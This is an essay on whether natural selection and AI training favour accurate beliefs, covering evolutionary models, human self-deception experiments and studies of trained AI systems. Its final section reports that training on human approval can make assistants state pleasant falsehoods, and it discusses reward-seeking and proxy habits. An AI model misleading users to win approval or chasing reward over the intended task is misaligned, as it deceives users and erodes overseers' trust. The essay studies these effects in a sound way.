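In both environments, the third mouse does as well as the better of the other two, and it has no false beliefs.

The same reply works for an example of Christopher Peacocke's that a commenter recounts on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019). A prey animal sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, which helps it survive. An animal that saw the distance correctly could survive just as well by running when the predator was 30 feet away.

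In 2001, Christopher Stephens, who named Stich's argument "better safe than sorry", modelled minds with both beliefs and desires. In such a mind, a strong desire to avoid cats can produce caution without inaccurate beliefs. Stephens concluded that selection favours reliable ways of forming beliefs in a broad range of circumstances, but not all.

In 2009, Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett looked for false beliefs that evolution might have favoured in their own right. They excluded cautious policies that don't commit an animal to any belief, and errors that are only by-products of a system biased towards caution. Of the candidates they surveyed, only positive illusions, such as an inflated view of one's own abilities, met their criteria.

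The third mouse needs a more complicated mind. A simple animal may have only an alarm that either goes off or doesn't, and where missing a predator is dangerous, selection will favour alarms that go off too easily. But it isn't obvious that such an alarm amounts to a belief that a cat is present. If it means only that a cat might be present, the jumpy mouse makes far fewer mistakes than it seemed to.

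Many errors are also equally harmful in either direction. Nanay considers an animal reaching for an apple. The animal has to represent the apple's position, size and weight, and it will miss if it misjudges the position in either direction. He concludes that selection favours accuracy in the representations that directly guide an action, but not in representations generally.

### A frog that is never wrong

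Roche and Sober show in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs* that if two animals form beliefs about the same proposition, and both benefit from being right about it, the one that makes fewer errors does better. This need not hold when the animals distinguish different things.

One of their frogs doesn't distinguish flies from airgun pellets. Whenever either goes past, it believes "that's a fly or a pellet", which is always true, and eats it. Another frog tries to tell them apart and eats only what it takes to be a fly. It sometimes makes mistakes, but it does better than the error-free frog if

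c × s₂ × (1 − e₂) > b × s₁ × e₁

Here c is what the frog loses by eating a pellet, and b is what it gains by eating a fly. A pellet goes past with probability s₂ and a fly with probability s₁. The frog mistakes a pellet for a fly with probability e₂ and a fly for a pellet with probability e₁. The left-hand side is the loss the frog avoids by leaving pellets alone, and the right-hand side is the gain it misses by leaving flies alone.

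In one of Roche and Sober's examples, pellets are five times as common as flies, and a frog loses 80 by eating a pellet and gains 2 by eating a fly. The discriminating frog can confuse flies and pellets 99 per cent of the time and still do better than the error-free one.

Error looks surprisingly useful in this comparison because the error-free frog, which eats every pellet, is a weak competitor. A frog with the same true beliefs would lose much less if it ate nothing that flew past. To beat that frog in the same environment, the discriminating frog would have to be wrong less than once in 201 times. A frog may therefore do well to risk error for a more informative belief, but how much error it can tolerate depends on what it would do without that belief.

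### Fitness beats truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues make the more radical claim that selection tends to eliminate accurate perception. Mark et al. (2010) compare perception to the icons on a computer desktop, which help people use the machine without resembling anything inside it. Such an interface can also save time and energy by leaving out most of the information.

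In *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, Hoffman, Singh and Mark support this claim with evolutionary games and genetic algorithms. In the genetic algorithms, simulated creatures start with random ways of perceiving, collect payoffs from the resources they choose, and reproduce according to those payoffs. Small mutations then introduce new ways of perceiving.

The creatures in these models see each resource as one of a few colours. Their perception counts as truthful if the colours preserve the order of the quantities, so that, for example, every blue resource contains more than every green one. A frog's eggs might survive only in moderately salty water. Very fresh and very salty pools would look different to a frog that perceives truthfully, but a frog with an interface might see both as red because both would kill its eggs. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash conclude in *The interface theory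 of perception* that truthful perception survives only if fitness consistently rises or consistently falls as the perceived quantity increases.

In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez rebuilt the model with four colours. When the middle quantity was best, the best truthful perception earned an average of 0.48 out of 1, while the best interface earned 0.67. When more was always better, the best perception was truthful. The truthful creature does worse when the middle quantity is best partly because it must choose the highest-ranked colour, and its colours are ranked by quantity. If the quantity is a banana's ripeness, for example, it will choose a rotten black banana over a yellow one. It would make fewer such mistakes if it could see ripeness accurately but prefer a colour from the middle of the range.

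In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017) prove a theorem that uses a different definition of truthfulness. It compares two strategies that both start with the correct probabilities for the state of the world, given what the creature senses. A creature using the "Truth" strategy chooses as if the most probable state were certain. A creature using the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of all possible states, weighted by their probabilities.

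In their example, a creature chooses between two foods that produce different sensations.

| Type of food | Fitness | Probability given sensation 1 | Probability given sensation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| B | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| C | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

The Truth creature takes sensation 1 to mean food B and sensation 2 to mean food C. It prefers B, so it chooses sensation 1 and gets an average of 5. The Fitness-only creature chooses sensation 2, because that choice is more likely to produce food A, and gets an average of 6.6.

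According to the theorem, if there are n possible sensations and fitness values and prior probabilities are chosen at random, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). This lower bound is a third for 4 sensations and about 98 per cent for 100. The proof treats the two strategies' top-ranked sensations as unrelated. But if each sensation left almost no doubt about the state of the world, both strategies would nearly always choose the same sensation.

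The theorem does little to weaken the usefulness premise, because the winning Fitness-only creature uses more accurate information than the losing Truth creature. It considers the one-in-five chance of food A, which the Truth creature ignores. Kornblith allowed that accurate probabilities would work as well as true beliefs, and Good's ideal agent chooses the same way the Fitness-only creature does.

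Prakash and colleagues say they gave both creatures probabilities about the world to compare them on equal terms. They doubt that real perception involves estimating the state of the objective world. An animal could be born preferring sensation 2 without representing any probabilities, but that preference would be useful only while the payoffs stayed roughly the same.

Other critics dispute what Hoffman and his colleagues mean by truth. Hoffman and his colleagues cite the male Australian jewel beetle, which tries to mate with beer bottles that are shiny and brown like the females. Cohen (2015), in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception*, thinks their case rests on misunderstandings. Martínez reports Cohen's suggestion that the beetle may correctly perceive a shiny brown surface, and that its perception may never have represented a female.

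A frog's interface might also be accurate about payoffs, even if it is inaccurate about salt. Hoffman rejects this in a rejoinder published in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019). He holds that perceptual experiences are good enough to beat competitors but don't accurately represent fitness or objective features of the world. Yet if the colours the frog sees reliably show which pools are good for its eggs, it has the information about consequences that Kornblith thinks every agent needs, and it can choose well without knowing how salty the water is.

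### Changing goals and fixed perception

A frog has goals besides laying eggs. In 2012, Hoffman and Manish Singh considered whether having more goals would make perception truthful. They saw no principled reason why it should, but left the question open. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) tested the question with a similar simulation in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*.

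The simulated world contains resources in 11 quantities, and each creature sees every quantity as either red or green. Perception counts as truthful if a single dividing line separates the two colours. Each simulation starts with 1,000 creatures with random perceptions, about 99 per cent of which are untruthful. In every generation, the creatures make 100 choices among between 2 and 11 resources. A creature always knows which payoffs currently apply, works out which colour is better on average and picks a resource of that colour. Its goal can change from one choice to the next, but it sees each quantity as the same colour for life. Creatures that collect more leave more offspring, and each of the 11 colours an offspring inherits has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching.

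Berke and colleagues ran this 1,000 times for each number of possible tasks, with a different set of payoffs for each task. The table shows how often truthful perception was the most common kind after 1,500 generations.

| Possible tasks | Simulations in which truthful perception won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With 2,000 tasks, 82 per cent of all the creatures ended up with a dividing line as close to the middle as possible with 11 quantities. With a single task, the few truthful winners mostly won by accident, because the best resources in those simulations happened to be near one end.

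Two tasks can be enough for truthful perception to win if they are different. In a second set of simulations, creatures had two tasks whose payoffs overlapped to varying degrees. Interface perception won 90 per cent of the time when the payoffs were nearly identical. Truthful perception won 91 per cent of the time when they overlapped by about half, and every time when they overlapped by about a tenth. Truthful perception needed so many tasks to win in the first set because Berke and colleagues had drawn them at random, and many were similar.

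An invented example shows why changing goals make this difference. Suppose a frog can see only two colours, pools come in four equally common levels of saltiness, and the frog has three goals.

| Goal | Level 1 (fresh) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (very salty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay eggs | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Find larvae to eat | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill a skin fungus | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

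If the frog sees salt levels 2 and 3 as green and levels 1 and 4 as red, it will get 10 when it lays eggs. But when it looks for larvae or the fungus, each colour includes one good pool and one bad one, so it can expect only 5 for each, which makes 20 in total. If it sees levels 1 and 2 as green and levels 3 and 4 as red, it can expect 5 for eggs but 10 for each of the other goals, which makes 25. Pools with similar amounts of salt tend to have similar payoffs, so grouping neighbouring levels works fairly well for many goals, while grouping fresh water with very salty water works well only for goals for which both have similar payoffs.

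The frog would do even better if its colours could change with its goals, since it would then get 10 each time, so the argument depends on perception being fixed. As evidence that it is, Berke and colleagues point to visual illusions in which two lines still look unequal after a person has measured them and found them equal. Some researchers reported that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, but the effect disappeared when experimenters gave participants another explanation for the backpack. Whether goals can alter perception is still controversial, and Berke and colleagues claim only that varied goals will favour truthful perception if perception can't change with them.

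The result also requires similar quantities to have similar payoffs. If payoffs varied at random, no way of grouping the quantities would be better than any other. Creatures that could perceive more dimensions than they had tasks might also develop a separate interface for each task. The winning creatures know very little, since they see only whether a quantity is in the upper or lower half of the range. The simulation shows that selection can favour preserving the order of quantities. Berke and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that humans perceive the world as it is, but they accept that an interface may be enough for an animal with few goals, such as a dung beetle.

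Martínez found a similar effect with only two contexts. Some bark beetles choose a tree by combining its smell with the colour of its bark. In his model, a weak smell is best if the bark is dark and a strong one is best if it is light, so smell alone can't indicate how good a tree is. The beetle does better if it perceives how strong the smell is and combines this with the colour it sees. Truthful perception scored 0.66, compared with 0.44 for the best interface. It did better whenever the best smell strengths for dark and light bark were reasonably far apart.

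Changes in the environment may have a similar effect to changes in goals. Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, argue that Hoffman's model neglects environmental change, and that creatures with at least partly accurate perception do better once the model includes it. These findings all support the condition that an agent must face varied or unforeseeable choices, as do the theorems showing that competence at a wide range of goals requires an accurate world model.

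### Reproduction and other goals

The payoffs in these models represent reproduction, but the arithmetic would be the same if they represented happiness or the number of paperclips made. The models can therefore show which kinds of perception would serve an agent with given goals. They can't show that human minds serve human desires, because natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors reproduce, and people want many other things.

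Selection may also have made minds more reliable about some subjects than others. McGrath suggests that the standard of reliability might be high for perception and lower for moral or religious beliefs. Van Eyghen and Bennett, in *Did natural selection select for true religious beliefs?*, note that the case that selection favored true beliefs is much less certain for religion and morality than for common sense. Someone whose strongest desire is to please God needs true beliefs about religion, but her ancestors' survival is little evidence that she has them.

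A false belief that helped those ancestors reproduce may still be bad for a person with other priorities. Suppose that a camper has inherited the jumpy mouse's tendency and believes that every rustle outside her tent is a predator. Losing sleep may hardly affect her chances of having children, but she hates it, so each false alarm is a loss of 20 for her instead of 1. If 10 rustles in 100 are predators, she loses 1,800 from her 90 false alarms, whereas she would lose 200 by forming beliefs as the calm mouse does. Her false belief is useful only to someone who minds false alarms much less than she does. Given these losses, she should get up only if the chance of a predator is above one in six. If she could judge that chance accurately, she could weigh it against whatever she happened to care about.

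## Experiments on people who gain from error or ignorance

The camper would be better off without her false belief, but other mistakes might be worth keeping, and McGrath's mixed mind would make only those. Psychologists and economists have studied people who gain from overrating themselves and people who refuse to learn things that matter to them. These studies are easy to over-interpret, because a person can prefer not to know something without being better off for it, or gain from a false belief in one situation and lose by it in others. The mixed mind is a real option only if the false belief helps her and does little damage elsewhere.

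### Confidence before an interview

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves so that they can deceive others more convincingly, because someone who believes her own exaggerations won't show the signs of lying. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested this idea on 288 people in Munich, who took an intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, who played employers, that they had done well. The other half were not told this. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, and honest estimates gave them a better chance of winning €3.

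The people who expected to persuade someone were more confident, and a follow-up with 400 people found the same. The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Experiment | Average estimate, told nothing | Average estimate, expecting to persuade | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
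| Main (288 people) | 57.8% | 62.0% | 0.23 |
| Follow-up (400 people) | 54.4% | 60.8% | 0.32 |

Two of every four people are in the top two, so accurate estimates would average 50 per cent. Both groups were overconfident, and in the main experiment the prospect of an interview raised the average overestimate from about 8 percentage points to 12. This increase is not statistically significant if one unusually modest person is left out of the comparison group, which makes the follow-up important.

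To test whether confidence helps contestants impress employers, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave each contestant a hint about their result that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some contestants therefore became more confident than others by luck. Each contestant then told an employer face to face, in one sentence, how likely they were to be in the top two. For every extra percentage point of private confidence, the employer's estimate of the contestant rose by 0.32 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). At that rate, the extra 4.2 points of confidence in the main experiment would raise an employer's estimate by about 1.3 points.

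This is good evidence that a false belief can help someone in an interview, though only modestly. The gain also came at other contestants' expense, since each employer's four estimates had to add up to 200 per cent. If all four contestants had become equally overconfident, none would have gained.

An accurate person who was willing to lie might have got some of the same benefit. Among contestants with the same private confidence, those who claimed ten points more aloud received estimates about three points higher. The claims were not randomly assigned, so this comparison is weaker than the one based on misleading hints. Schwardmann and van der Weele think contestants' words and behavior mattered about equally.

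A separate team, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), found the same pattern. People overestimated their performance more when they expected to persuade others, and the added confidence made them more persuasive. When offered information about their performance, they also searched in a way likely to bring good news. Soldà explains that the comparison group aimed to be accurate. She also describes an experiment by Gary Charness and others in which people stated more confidence when this would deter a rival from entering a tournament, though they may not have felt the confidence they stated.

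The Munich experiments barely tested whether overconfidence does damage elsewhere. A contestant's belief affected only one other choice, the private estimate, and errors there cost almost nothing. If the scheme draws its odds evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, someone whose true chance is 50 per cent but who reports 62 per cent loses €3 × 0.12² / 2, or about 2 cents, on average. The employers also never saw the contestants again, whereas in a real job an employer would find out how good the new employee was, and the employee would have to decide which tasks to accept.

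### Whether the error spreads

In 2011 Zoë Chance, Michael Norton, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely published experiments in which a flattering belief did affect a later choice. According to National Geographic's *People don’t know when they’re lying to themselves*, 76 students took a maths test, and half of them had the answers printed at the bottom of the page. All of them then predicted their scores on a longer test for which nobody would have the answers. Those who had seen the answers predicted 81 per cent, and the others predicted 72 per cent. The two groups did equally well on that test.

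In another version, Chance and her co-authors offered students up to $20 for doing well on the second test and predicting their score correctly. Those who had seen the answers still predicted too high, and they earned less as a result. A person with a well-run mixed mind would have enjoyed the first score, then set the flattering belief aside when money was at stake.

Chance and her co-authors also asked 36 people to imagine the whole procedure. Those who imagined having the answers expected a high first score, but didn't foresee that the score would inflate their next prediction. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to manage useful false beliefs, because an unexpected effect is hard to contain.

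Chance, Gino and colleagues (2015), in *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, gave 71 people four short trivia tests. Half of the participants had the answers to the first test, and they averaged 7.89 out of 10 on it, compared with 4.51 for the others. Nobody had answers to the later tests, and before predicting each score, everyone could look at the questions and see that there was no answer key.

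| Test | Saw answers on Test 1: predicted | Saw answers on Test 1: scored | Never saw answers: predicted | Never saw answers: scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.28 | 4.94 | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 5.72 | 5.06 | 5.06 | 4.77 |
| 4 | 5.53 | 5.11 | 5.03 | 4.86 |

The people who had seen the answers predicted 1.34 points too many on the second test (d = 0.73), 0.66 on the third (d = 0.35) and 0.42 on the fourth, where the error was no longer statistically significant. Chance and colleagues conclude that people gave up the false belief only after repeated evidence against it. But the other group also predicted slightly too high each time, and subtracting their error leaves about 0.9, 0.4 and 0.25 points caused by the answers. Even the largest of these was far smaller than the boost the answers had given to the first score, so people had discounted most of that boost straight away.

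In a second study with 148 people, participants were given the answers again on the third test, and they again overpredicted their scores on the fourth. Taking a test without the answers in between had not prevented this.

These findings need independent confirmation for another reason. In *Data Falsificada (Part 2)*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) present part of what they describe as evidence of fraud in four papers that Gino co-authored. All three of her co-authors on the 2015 paper state that she wasn't involved in collecting its data. Their statements appear on Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report who collected the data for joint papers.

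Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) confirmed the finding in China. In *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception*, 64 students judged which side of a picture contained more dots. For 34 of them, the answers appeared below the pictures in the first of four tests. Everyone took the four tests twice. In the second round, they were told after the second and third tests that their score was below average. The table gives the average overprediction (predicted score minus actual score) out of 20.

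| Test | No feedback: saw answers | No feedback: never saw them | Negative feedback: saw answers | Negative feedback: never saw them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.50 | 3.54 | 2.97 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 3.27 | 2.80 | 1.91 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 0.73 | 0.06 |

On the second test, those who had seen the answers predicted significantly higher scores than the others in both rounds, though they did no better. This repeats the main finding of 2011 with a different task and team. Liu and colleagues credit negative feedback with making the false belief fade, but taking a test without help may have been enough. The extra overprediction among those who had seen the answers was gone by the fourth test even when nobody received feedback. Feedback did reduce overprediction, but it did so for everybody, including people who had never seen the answers. The round with feedback also always came second, so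 practice may explain part of the improvement.

The answer-key studies therefore show that a flattering belief can spread to a paid decision about the same ability. They don't show that it spreads to unrelated subjects, since nobody tested whether students who overrated their maths also made worse decisions about other things. The error also didn't last long, at least when the next test followed within minutes. Corrections are rarely so quick and clear outside the laboratory, so a false belief might survive longer there. But a correction that ends the damage by removing the belief also removes any comfort or persuasive power it brought. To benefit from such a belief over a lifetime, a person would need to hold it in interviews and drop it when she plans her work, which no one in these experiments had to do for more than about an hour.

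### Choosing not to know

The effects of ignorance may be easier to limit than those of error. Someone who refuses to learn when she will die knows she lacks that information, so she can still look up how long people her age usually live and save for retirement accordingly.

Many people want ignorance of this kind. *Cassandra's Regret* (Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, 2017) reports interviews with representative samples of 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain. The table shows some of the German answers.

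| Would you want to know … | Said no |
|---|---|
| when your partner will die? | 89.5% |
| when you will die? | 87.7% |
| on your wedding day, whether you will divorce? | 86.5% |
| the result of a recorded football match you are watching? | 76.9% |
| what you are getting for Christmas? | 59.6% |
| the sex of your child before birth? | 40.3% |

The Spanish results were similar overall. Only about 1 per cent of people in either country wanted to know the answer to all ten questions. The football question shows that the filmgoer's wish for ignorance is ordinary. People also seem to decide topic by topic whether they want to know. Those who didn't want to know when they would die usually didn't want to know the cause either, but this didn't predict well whether they wanted to know about the match or the baby.

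The surveys asked hypothetical questions, and people don't always do what they say they would. For example, more people say they would take a medical test than actually take one. The surveys are good evidence of what people prefer, but they didn't measure whether not knowing made anyone happier.

The theory that Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero propose shows how these can come apart. They suggest that people avoid whichever option could lead to the greatest regret. In one of their examples, a 50-year-old values learning the time of her death at −50 if she will die early, 0 if she will live to about the average age and +20 if she will live long. Finding out could cost her 50, and staying ignorant could cost her at most the 20 she would have gained from good news, so she prefers not to know. Now suppose, to add some figures, that the probabilities of these outcomes are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. She can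 then expect

0.1 × (−50) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × 20 = 7

from finding out. She prefers ignorance although, by her own valuations, she could expect to be better off knowing.

### Huntington's disease

*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) studies people who faced such a choice in real life. Huntington's disease gradually destroys movement and thought, usually from about the age of 40, and has no cure. The child of someone with the disease has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it. A genetic test that costs a few hundred dollars can show with certainty whether the child has inherited it.

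Oster and colleagues used data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk of Huntington's disease and hadn't taken the genetic test for it when they joined the study. Researchers interviewed and examined them about every nine months for up to ten years. Only about 7 per cent took the test in that time. People were more likely to take it as signs of the disease appeared.

Those who stayed untested could still have judged their chances accurately, but most didn't. As the signs became stronger and the true probability rose towards 100 per cent, their average estimate rose only from about 40 per cent to just over 50. Among people whose examiners were at least 99 per cent confident that they had the disease, 11 per cent said they had no chance of carrying the gene.

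Their plans were even more optimistic. People who knew that they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew that they didn't, and they also made more major changes to their finances and leisure. Untested people mostly behaved like those who knew they didn't carry it, though someone who thinks her chance is 50 per cent might be expected to fall between the two. This was true even when their symptoms made the disease more than 90 per cent likely, although retirement was a partial exception in the group with the strongest signs.

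Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2012), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, found that people who expect shorter lives because of Huntington's disease complete less education and job training. An untested carrier may spend years training for a career she will be too ill to pursue.

Oster and colleagues nevertheless argue that avoiding the test may be the best choice for some people, because hope is pleasant. In their model, a healthy life with suitable plans is worth 1 and a life with the disease and suitable plans is worth 0. Unsuitable plans reduce either value by L. People also enjoy looking forward to the future they expect, and w measures how much this counts. If an untested person with probability p of having the disease believes she is healthy and plans accordingly, a free test is worth

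p × (L − w)

Suppose that p is 0.5 and w is 0.4. If she loses 0.3 from bad plans, the test is worth −0.05 and she should refuse it, but if she loses 0.5, it is worth +0.05 and she should take it. Good's theorem doesn't apply because the test might destroy hope, which she values.

The model explains how ignorance could make someone better off, but the study didn't measure w or whether ignorance had that effect. People's refusal to take the test can't establish that refusing was good for them. The model also doesn't cover someone who holds a false hope but plans on a more accurate belief. It assumes that people must act on the belief they have adopted, so a false hope always affects their plans. The hope can still be worth having if the comfort outweighs the damage.

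Over ten years, researchers can observe careers and marriages, which they cannot do in a laboratory session. However, people chose whether to take the test, and those who took it may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their plans. The Munich experiments avoided this problem by assigning people at random, but each assignment lasted only about an hour.

It is also unclear whether the optimism was a way of coping. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that the disease damages parts of the brain that people need to recognise their own impairments. In Oster and colleagues' data, the people with the most visible symptoms were the most likely to say they had no chance of carrying the gene. A model in which people choose comforting beliefs predicts the opposite, because false hope does more harm as the risk rises. Brain damage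 can't explain the optimism of people who don't carry the gene, but it may explain much of the most extreme denial.

Klinowski and Paulsen describe another study that followed people who knew they carried the gene. Half of those who developed visible symptoms didn't notice them at first, and they were less likely to report depression than those who noticed. This is some evidence that they felt better for not noticing, although the disease could have affected both their mood and their awareness.

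Other studies they review found that patients who underestimate their own impairments can judge the same impairments accurately in other people. Their error is confined to their own health, and a mixed mind requires roughly this kind of confinement. But the error still matters when they decide whether to drive, keep working or see a doctor.

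## Studies of trained AI systems

Unlike with patients, researchers can choose what an AI system learns from and what earns it a reward. They can then copy the system, change its situation and question each copy separately. This lets them test whether success brings accurate beliefs. Bostrom's prediction that capable agents will seek knowledge and the proof that broadly competent agents must have a world model both suggest that it should. But a real system may be good at far fewer things than the proof assumes.

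### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted orbits almost perfectly but didn't explain them. Isaac Newton later derived Kepler's rules from laws of force and motion that also apply to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a neural network that learned to predict orbits would also learn the laws that explain them. They simulated planets moving around suns and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems not in its training data.

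Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit, using only a small set of correct examples. A network that already relied on Newton's laws should have been able to predict the rest, but this one did so poorly. When they searched for a formula that fitted its predictions across many solar systems, they found one that looked nothing like Newton's law, and the formula changed with the sample of data used. They conclude that the network had learned rules of thumb for particular tasks.

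A shortage of data doesn't seem to explain the failure. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that it occurred even with 20 billion tokens, the small units into which a transformer's data is divided. The paper argues that inductive biases guide which world models transformers learn. An inductive bias is a tendency to extrapolate one way when the data allows several. If this is right, two networks could predict orbits equally well and still have different world models.

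Vafa and colleagues use inductive bias to test networks in other domains, including the board game Othello. They give each board position a random label, 0 or 1, train the network on a few labelled games, and see how it labels others. They repeat this with many sets of labels. Two games that reach the same position by different moves should get the same label, and games that reach different positions should often get different ones. The Othello networks did poorly, because they tended to treat two positions as the same if both allowed the same next moves, even when the pieces were arranged differently.

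This test shows what a network relies on, which may differ from what it represents. Researchers often look for a world model by training a simple program to read the state of the board from a network's internal activity. But Vafa and colleagues point out that several different descriptions of the board may be readable from the same activity, so a successful reading doesn't establish which one the network uses.

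The orbit network is weak evidence against the usefulness premise. It was accurate about the one thing its training rewarded, and Kepler's example shows that predicting a planet's position doesn't require a theory of gravity. It also had no options to choose between. Its lack of such a theory hurt its performance only when the task changed, as one would expect if accuracy matters most to agents that face varied choices. Vafa and colleagues also found that networks with more accurate inductive biases did better on new tasks that depended on the underlying world model. This supports the premise directly, although those networks may have had other advantages.

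### Detours

A year before *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, its forerunner *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested networks trained on routes through Manhattan. Researchers gave each network a starting point and a destination that were not paired in its training data, and the network produced a route turn by turn.

Two routes that end at the same intersection allow the same onward journeys, so a network with an accurate map should treat them alike. On one measure of this, a network trained on random walks through the streets scored 100 per cent when the researchers looked only one turn ahead, but 50 per cent when they considered onward journeys of every length needed to tell intersections apart. Someone who checked only whether each next turn was legal would have thought its map was perfect. Similarly, the theorems show that nobody can recover a world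 model from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes.

The same study compared two Othello networks, one trained on computer-generated games and the other on championship games. When the researchers replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones, the first network still made almost no illegal moves, but the second failed immediately.

The variety of positions may explain the difference. Good players avoid most legal moves, so championship games contain few of the odd positions that a detour produces. But there are also far fewer championship games than a computer can generate, and the comparison doesn't show whether the variety of positions or the number of games explains the difference.

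The network trained on computer-generated games had recovered the true rules of the board by the measures used in 2024, whereas the later study found that Othello networks relied mostly on which moves were legal. The two findings are compatible because a network can track a game well enough to continue it without using the arrangement of the pieces when it learns something new.

Networks that act, rather than only predict, provide some evidence on the other side. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents to survive in ForageWorld, a simulated world where they had to explore and remember where food was. The arenas varied, and the agents learned from reward without a built-in model of their surroundings. They still developed a memory for food patches, systematic ways of exploring and a form of planning. By contrast, the agents Richens and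 colleagues used to test their method of recovering world models had explicit models from the start.

ForageWorld meets several of the conditions under which accuracy should be useful. The agents act on what they remember, and no single habit would work in every arena. Their knowledge is limited to food and how to reach it, but that is the knowledge their reward depends on.

### When reward pays for approval

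A forager can't eat food that isn't there, so its reward depends on the facts. Companies often train AI assistants on human approval instead, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. This makes the assistant more likely to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly, which sometimes include pleasant falsehoods.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines how reinforcement learning from human feedback affects an assistant's statements and beliefs in simulated marketplace scenarios. The researchers control one feature in each scenario, so they know the truth about it. Another language model classifies what the assistant says about the feature as positive, negative or uncertain. To estimate the assistant's belief, the researchers ask it a multiple-choice question and record the probability it assigns to each answer, not just the answer it would choose.

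Researchers need to measure both what an assistant says and how probable it takes the claim to be. Suppose a camera isn't waterproof. Before training, the assistant gives "waterproof" a probability of 10 per cent and tells buyers that the camera won't survive a swim. After training, it tells them that the camera will. If the probability is still 10 per cent, only the assistant's statements have changed. If it has risen to 90 per cent, the training has also given the assistant a false belief.

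The study finds that training on approval can make assistants more prone to what it calls bullshit, which means making statements without regard for whether they are true. It also uses a stricter sense, in which the speaker pretends to express a sincere belief to achieve a hidden end. What an assistant says can therefore differ from what it appears to believe, so its false statements are poor evidence that its beliefs are false. The study measures belief through multiple-choice answers, but the assistant has learned to produce these too, so the training might change them without changing the information it uses elsewhere.

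The usefulness premise implies that accurate beliefs would help a system trained on approval to win approval, not that the system will be honest. The most useful beliefs would be about what people like to hear. Accurate beliefs about the camera would matter less unless buyers could check the claims. The contestants in Munich became more persuasive when they were privately overconfident, but an assistant that only writes text has no face or voice to reveal its doubts, so it may be able to sound confident while keeping an accurate estimate.

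### How reward changes a trait

Biologists describe how selection changes a trait with an equation named after George Price. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models. In its simplified setting, a system responds to a fixed set of prompts, and each possible response has a score s for how strongly it displays some trait. The number ω says how many times more likely a response is after a training step than before it. If T is the average level of the trait, then

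change in T = Cov(ω, s) = average of (ω × s) − T

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when the responses that training strengthens tend to be those that display the trait.

Suppose that a system checks the facts before answering in 20 per cent of cases. If a training step makes checking 1.5 times as likely, the rate rises to 30 per cent. If raters prefer quick, confident answers and the step instead makes checking half as likely, the rate falls to 10 per cent. If the system never checks the facts to begin with, the rate stays at zero, however useful checking would be.

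Accuracy therefore spreads in this setting only if the system already shows some of it and the responses that training strengthens tend to be accurate, though accuracy need not be what earns the reward. An observer can't tell how a trait developed from the rewards alone. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes runs with identical rewards throughout in which the trait developed differently. Real networks are more complicated, since strengthening one response can change many others.

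### Does varied training favour accurate beliefs?

A system can also earn its reward for the wrong reason. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right. It didn't need to know where the coin was, just as Omohundro's agent on a line needed only the habit of moving left.

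Varied training makes such habits less effective. Suppose a company trains a system for 12,000 rounds, split evenly among its environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 1,000 rounds of practice if there are 12 environments, but only 10 if there are 1,200. A strategy that works in every environment can benefit from all 12,000 rounds either way, as long as practice in one environment strengthens it in the others.

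*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. The main example is reward-seeking, which *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) defines as reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting accordingly. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies the variety required by roughly the same factor.

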